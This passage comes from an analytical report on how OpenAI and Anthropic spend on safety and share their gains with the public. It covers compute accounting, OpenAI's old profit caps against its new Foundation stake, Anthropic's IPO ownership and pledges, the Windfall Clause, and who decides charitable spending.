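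They concede that a lab under pressure could still manipulate the basic version of the method by misclassifying research or using computers outside the system. With further checks, they think the error could fall to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire share of computing that Anthropic was reported to spend on safety. The method could then detect a cut in capabilities research from two-thirds of a lab's computing to a fifth, but not a rise in safety research from 6% to 8%.

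Its purpose is also slightly different, since Dean and Larsen mainly want to verify that labs are slowing down. Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and largely ignore activities that use little computing. That makes sense for limiting dangerous progress, but it would be a poor way to measure safety spending, because a few people with good ideas and modest computing can do important safety research. To show what they spend on safety, labs would also need to publish staff numbers and salaries.

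A lab that slows down also doesn't necessarily use most of the computing it frees for safety. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing to 19%. The share that goes to customers rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for research that doesn't significantly affect capabilities rises by only 7.

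The effect of extra safety computing also depends on where it comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better services. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. In the paper's main example, a lab racing ahead has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts that to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

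Those percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that two labs could each report devoting 10% to safety when one had given up revenue and the other had slowed its research. Gan also found that promising a fixed share before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. That gives some support to promises like OpenAI's, but not for research that advances both safety and capabilities, which is the hardest to classify.

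Audited figures from all five labs, using one definition over several years, would show whether the labs with mission bodies spend more on safety. The labs would also have to publish who set the safety share and which requests they refused to show that the mission bodies caused the difference. If Anthropic's managers proposed 7% and the Trust's directors insisted on 10%, the extra three percentage points would be due to the Trust.

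## Who gets the gains?

Most of the gains from OpenAI and Anthropic go to their shareholders, as at any other company, but both have set aside an unusually large part for the public. The OpenAI Foundation owns a little under a quarter of OpenAI's business, and Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will serve the public good. On paper those shares are worth roughly $400 billion, but very little of this has been turned into cash. The Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars of its 2026 grants by early December, and most of Anthropic's fifth has been pledged but not yet given.

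### How the profit caps divided the money

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. A $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, as the newsletter Market Memo explains. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

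Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit would get nothing until investors had received their maximum returns, and every dollar after that. The recapitalization replaced this claim with ordinary shares, so the nonprofit now gets a percentage of whatever the company pays its owners, starting with the first dollar.

Suppose investors put in $10 billion and their total returns are capped at ten times that, or $100 billion. The table compares the two arrangements in billions of dollars, leaving out employees' stakes and Microsoft's revenue share.

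| Total paid to owners | Investors, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 135 | 100 | 35 | 35.1 |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 260 |

Under the cap, the nonprofit gets everything above $100 billion, while the stake gives it 26% of the total. The two amounts are equal at a total of about $135 billion, because the other 74% is then $100 billion. The stake is better for the nonprofit if the company does moderately well, but the cap is much better if the company does extremely well.

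### What the Foundation holds now

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. OpenAI then sold new shares in a funding round that closed in March 2026 with $122 billion in commitments, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. The company was valued at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. If the Foundation bought no new shares, its stake fell to about 22%, or closer to 23% if OpenAI has not yet issued shares for the $35 billion that Amazon conditionally promised. Microsoft's stake shrank in about the same proportion.

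Dilution of this kind does not make the Foundation poorer, because it owns a smaller part of a company with more cash. At the price the new investors paid, its shares were worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that expires after 15 years. It entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold at that point, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above the threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI's public summary doesn't give the exact price threshold or the number of shares.

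A warrant's payment grows as the share price rises above the price set in the warrant. In a hypothetical example, a share costs $1 today and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. If the share price is $9 at the end, the warrant is worthless. If it is $20, the holder gains $10 per share, or $1,000 in all, which the company could pay with 50 shares.

The Foundation's latest tax filing gives a rough idea of the real warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. A Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), identifies the rights as warrants. If the $26.8 billion estimates the warrant's present value, it adds almost a fifth to the stake, though the Foundation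 could still get nothing from the warrant in 2040.

### Did the public lose hundreds of billions?

The harshest critics of OpenAI's recapitalization think it took a huge sum from the public. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, wrote that humanity was already entitled to "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

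These figures depend on how much investors could have received under the old caps. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated about $272 billion in total. On that estimate, the nonprofit would do better with the caps if OpenAI eventually paid its owners more than about $368 billion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $728 billion with the caps and $260 billion with the stake, a difference of $468 billion. thezvi thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and money raised later would have added to the caps. If the caps came to $500 billion, the difference on the same payout would be $240 billion.

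So the charge is about right if OpenAI pays out roughly a trillion dollars. But the nonprofit gave up a claim on future payments, and a valuation of $500 billion or $852 billion is only the price investors put on payments that may never come.

Defenders of the deal can reply that such an uncertain claim was worth much less than critics suppose, but the simplified example gives this reply limited support. If the company will pay out either $80 billion or $1 trillion, the old claim is worth more on average as long as the chance of the $1 trillion payout is above about 3%. Investors who value OpenAI at $852 billion clearly think an outcome on that scale is more likely than that.

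A charity may still have good reasons to prefer the smaller average. The first $20 billion probably does more good than the last $20 billion of a $900 billion fortune, since the best projects get money first. The money may also come sooner. Taylor emphasised that the Foundation now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have had to wait until investors had taken hundreds of billions.

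The old caps may also have left less for the nonprofit than they seemed to. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of $272 billion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in ten years. If OpenAI then paid out its first $1 trillion, investors could take all of it under the caps, whereas the nonprofit would receive $260 billion through its stake.

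The other defence is that the caps put off investors. SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring and on removing the caps, so at least one very large investor objected to them. thezvi answers that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps for existing ones, who had already put in their money. He thinks past investors, including Microsoft, received hundreds of billions of dollars in value for nothing.

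OpenAI did get something in return for removing the caps. It needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and in the same deal Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, as Transformer reported. Still, in the simplified example, the nonprofit gets $260 billion from a payout of $1 trillion under the new terms, and it would get as much under the cap from a payout of only $360 billion. Removing the cap would therefore have to make the company pay out almost three times as much for the nonprofit to break even.

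If the caps were not rising quickly, the public probably gave up a claim worth more on average than the one it got in return. The loss could be "hundreds of billions", but that figure is not established because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the old caps. thezvi himself thinks the Foundation's control rights matter more than its share of the profits, if those rights last and the Foundation uses them well.

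### Who owns Anthropic's value?

Anthropic never capped its investors' profits. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to the reporter Andrew Moran. The banks that ran the sale could buy another 147 million shares, which would raise the total to $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

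At the offer price, Anthropic's roughly 13.2 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Financial Express reported the founders' holdings from the amended prospectus.

| Holder | Part of the outstanding shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | About $161 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | About $150 billion |
| The seven co-founders | About 13%, counting some options | About $141 billion |
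| Buyers in the public offering | 7.4% | About $81 billion |
| The six companies besides Google that bought directly at the listing | 1.5%, not counting shares they already held | About $16 billion |
| Employees, venture capital funds, state funds and all others | About half | About $550 billion |

The seven founders each have between 241 and 245 million shares, about 1.70 billion in total. These figures include some stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares he can vote but may not own. That probably explains why Reuters gave a lower figure, about 10%, for the founders.

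The last row includes ordinary employees, whose combined stake Anthropic did not have to disclose. They also hold many options that are not yet outstanding shares. Counting all the shares it may have to issue, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and around $2 trillion at the opening price. A good part of the difference between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion will go to staff.

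The public could buy shares only after the price had risen very steeply. Investors who got shares in the offering made about 17% by the close of the first day, while Amazon and Google had got some of their shares for about a fortieth of the offer price. OpenAI is still private, but individuals could invest through banks for the first time in its $122 billion March round, and they put in about $3 billion.

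### Who is bound by Anthropic's promises?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offer price, 80% of their reported holdings is worth about $113 billion, and they would keep about $4 billion each on average. If they fulfill the pledge, it would be one of the largest charitable gifts ever made.

The pledge binds the founders as individuals, not Anthropic. A charity can sometimes enforce a donor's promise in court, but usually only if the donor made the promise to that charity. The founders are not known to have named recipients or set a deadline. Each could also honour the pledge by giving shares to their own foundation and then deciding for decades how it spends the money.

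The founders would lose little power over Anthropic by giving away the shares, because their special share carries a majority of the general vote no matter how few ordinary shares they own.

A pledge like this doesn't depend on a company's legal form either. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, when Facebook was an ordinary corporation that he controlled.

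Anthropic has promised a new Public Benefit Fund at least 5% of its stock, which would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price. The company suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. These could include workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The fund could also receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% increase in the company's valuation above a set baseline, but only if the board agrees (The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). If the baseline were $1.1 trillion and the valuation rose 50% above it, the fund's stake would rise from 5% to 7%, worth about $115 billion. Issuing these shares would reduce the percentage that other shareholders own.

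The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it is not allowed to spend money on lobbying or political campaigns. The News International reported before the listing that the plan still needed shareholders' approval. The founders can now probably approve it with their own votes.

The promise is weaker than it first appears because Anthropic owns and controls the fund. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity that owns its shares outright, and two attorneys general can sue if its directors misuse them. Nothing in the reported terms would stop a later Anthropic board from spending more slowly or choosing different aims, and Delaware law would give that board wide protection if shareholders complained. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University predicted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that "the real test" would come if the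 public benefit became costly.

The public's strongest claim may be on shares that Anthropic's employees have already donated, because a completed gift, unlike a pledge, is generally irreversible. The company matches its employees' stock donations, and about half of them take part. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the founders' pledge, the staff programme and the fund. The founders and the fund account for around 13% to 15%, depending on whether one counts unissued shares, so the staff programme would have to supply most of the rest.

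Anthropic has also made smaller cash commitments. It has set aside $200 million to study AI's economic effects, and its Claude Corps programme pays people to work at nonprofits. At least 400 of these nonprofits will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits, according to Fortune (2026). Those grants total at least $4 million.

### What has the OpenAI Foundation given away?

OpenAI's nonprofit became rich suddenly. It received $4,433 in donations in 2024 and ended the year with about $14 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave away $7.6 million that year. Its spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up the for-profit business.

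In 2025 the Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, mostly from a $50 million fund for community groups. The recipients' work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

The Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience has no deadline, but in March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year and began to hire people to direct the spending. Jacob Trefethen, formerly a director at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, took charge of life sciences, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba of AI resilience (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). The first projects include Alzheimer's research, public health data, protection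 against biological threats and some grants for AI safety.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. That puts it ahead of schedule in approving grants, but at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

The Foundation's giving, at $1 billion, is still only about 0.5% of its $190 billion in wealth. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the Foundation would have to pay out over $8 billion a year, based on the $167 billion in the tax filing.

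The Foundation has fair reasons for starting slowly. It had almost no staff a year ago, and a charity that spends $8 billion in a hurry will waste some of it. It also owns shares in a private company, which are harder to sell than listed stock.

When the OpenAI Foundation sells shares, its job of funding grants will conflict with its job of overseeing OpenAI Group. Each share it sells to pay for medical research will leave it a little less able to stop other shareholders from removing OpenAI Group's directors. The amount it can give also depends on OpenAI's share price, so halting a release could leave less money for grants by lowering that price.

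### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, published *The Windfall Clause*. It proposes that an AI company sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. No company has ever earned that much. The share given away could rise with the profits, like a progressive income tax.

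World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% is $1.2 trillion. Suppose a clause requires a lab to give away 20% of any annual profit above that level. A lab that earns $1.5 trillion would give away 20% of the extra $300 billion, or $60 billion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $200 billion, even though that is more than any company has earned in a year.

The main argument for signing early is that the promise costs a company almost nothing while a windfall is unlikely. Its managers would find it much harder to give up the money once a windfall looked likely. Signing might also win goodwill from employees and governments. Shareholders could object to giving away profits, but directors could answer that the cost looked small when the company signed, and directors of a public-benefit corporation could defend the promise even more easily.

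No frontier lab is known to have adopted a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit caps, which it has since replaced, came closest. They sent everything above a ceiling to the nonprofit and were set to take effect at far lower profits than a Windfall Clause would. OpenAI's warrant and the extra shares for Anthropic's fund are also meant to increase the public's portion if the company does extraordinarily well. But both depend on the company's valuation or share price instead of its profits, and Anthropic's board can choose not to issue the extra shares.

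A trigger based on share value can capture gains that a trigger based on profits would miss. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, while its shareholders became hundreds of billions of dollars richer. A profit trigger would also give a company a reason to keep reported profits low, for example by spending them on data centres.

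### Taxes, pensions and free chatbots

The public also gains from labs that promise nothing to charity, because governments tax profits, wages and sales of shares. A company that makes a loss pays little or no tax on profits, so for now most of the tax from OpenAI and Anthropic probably comes from employees and investors who have become rich from them.

If Anthropic's employees and early investors sold $200 billion of shares and paid a quarter of it in tax, governments would collect $50 billion. That is almost as much as the Public Benefit Fund is worth, and no board could withhold it. Some of the money given to charity would otherwise go to such taxes, because American donors who give shares to a charity generally avoid the tax on their gain. If the founders sold their $113 billion of shares rather than donating them, and nearly all of it was profit, the federal government would collect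 roughly $27 billion at the top rate of about 24%.

Pension funds and other savers also own shares in the labs, mostly without having chosen them. A worker with $100,000 in a retirement fund that holds 4% of its money in Amazon has $4,000 of Amazon stock. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about 5% of Amazon, so about $200 of her savings depends on Anthropic. Singapore's citizens have a more direct interest, because GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, owns Anthropic shares. People with no savings in countries without such a fund get nothing in this way.

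The largest gains may go to people who use the products. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026 and just over 50 million paying subscribers, according to Verdict. If the free version is worth $5 a month to each of the other 850 million, they gain about $51 billion a year, more than a thousand times what the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025. The $5 is a guess, and some users would be better off without a chatbot that misleads them or harms their mental health.

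Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people judging OpenAI's nonprofit focus too much on money. He thinks it is equally important whether the product serves humanity as the founders envisioned. But free products do little to distinguish the labs with mission bodies from the others, because Google and Meta also give AI away to huge numbers of people. The OpenAI Foundation's shares provide a benefit that the ownership of Google and Meta does not.

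### Who chooses the causes?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep every promise, a few people will decide how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the public's name, and people who lose their jobs to AI will have no vote in those decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose its causes. Anthropic's board will direct its fund, and the founders can give their own money to whatever they like.

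Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, compares the OpenAI Foundation to a corporate foundation that will serve the business, as thezvi reported. Nonprofit advocates told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the consequences will reach well beyond OpenAI. The Foundation plans to fund work on how AI affects jobs and children's mental health, but researchers who depend on its grants may hesitate to publish findings that hurt ChatGPT. Grants for AI literacy and free credits for Claude may do good, but they also teach people to use the donor's product.

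In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of outside advisers, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta. It recommended that the nonprofit get much more money and consult communities widely about how AI affects them, but its advice was not binding. Letting the recipients or the public choose some of the Foundation's directors would be a stronger remedy, though under the present rules the directors choose their own successors.

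Taxes would leave these choices to elected governments, and a public wealth fund could leave them to individual citizens. But elected governments spend mostly on their own voters. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid the same sums to the US Treasury, a farmer in Kenya would be unlikely to see any of the money, though OpenAI promised to benefit "all of humanity". A private foundation can pay for a malaria vaccine even if American voters haven't asked for one. The farmer would have no say in that decision either, but she would be more likely to benefit from it.
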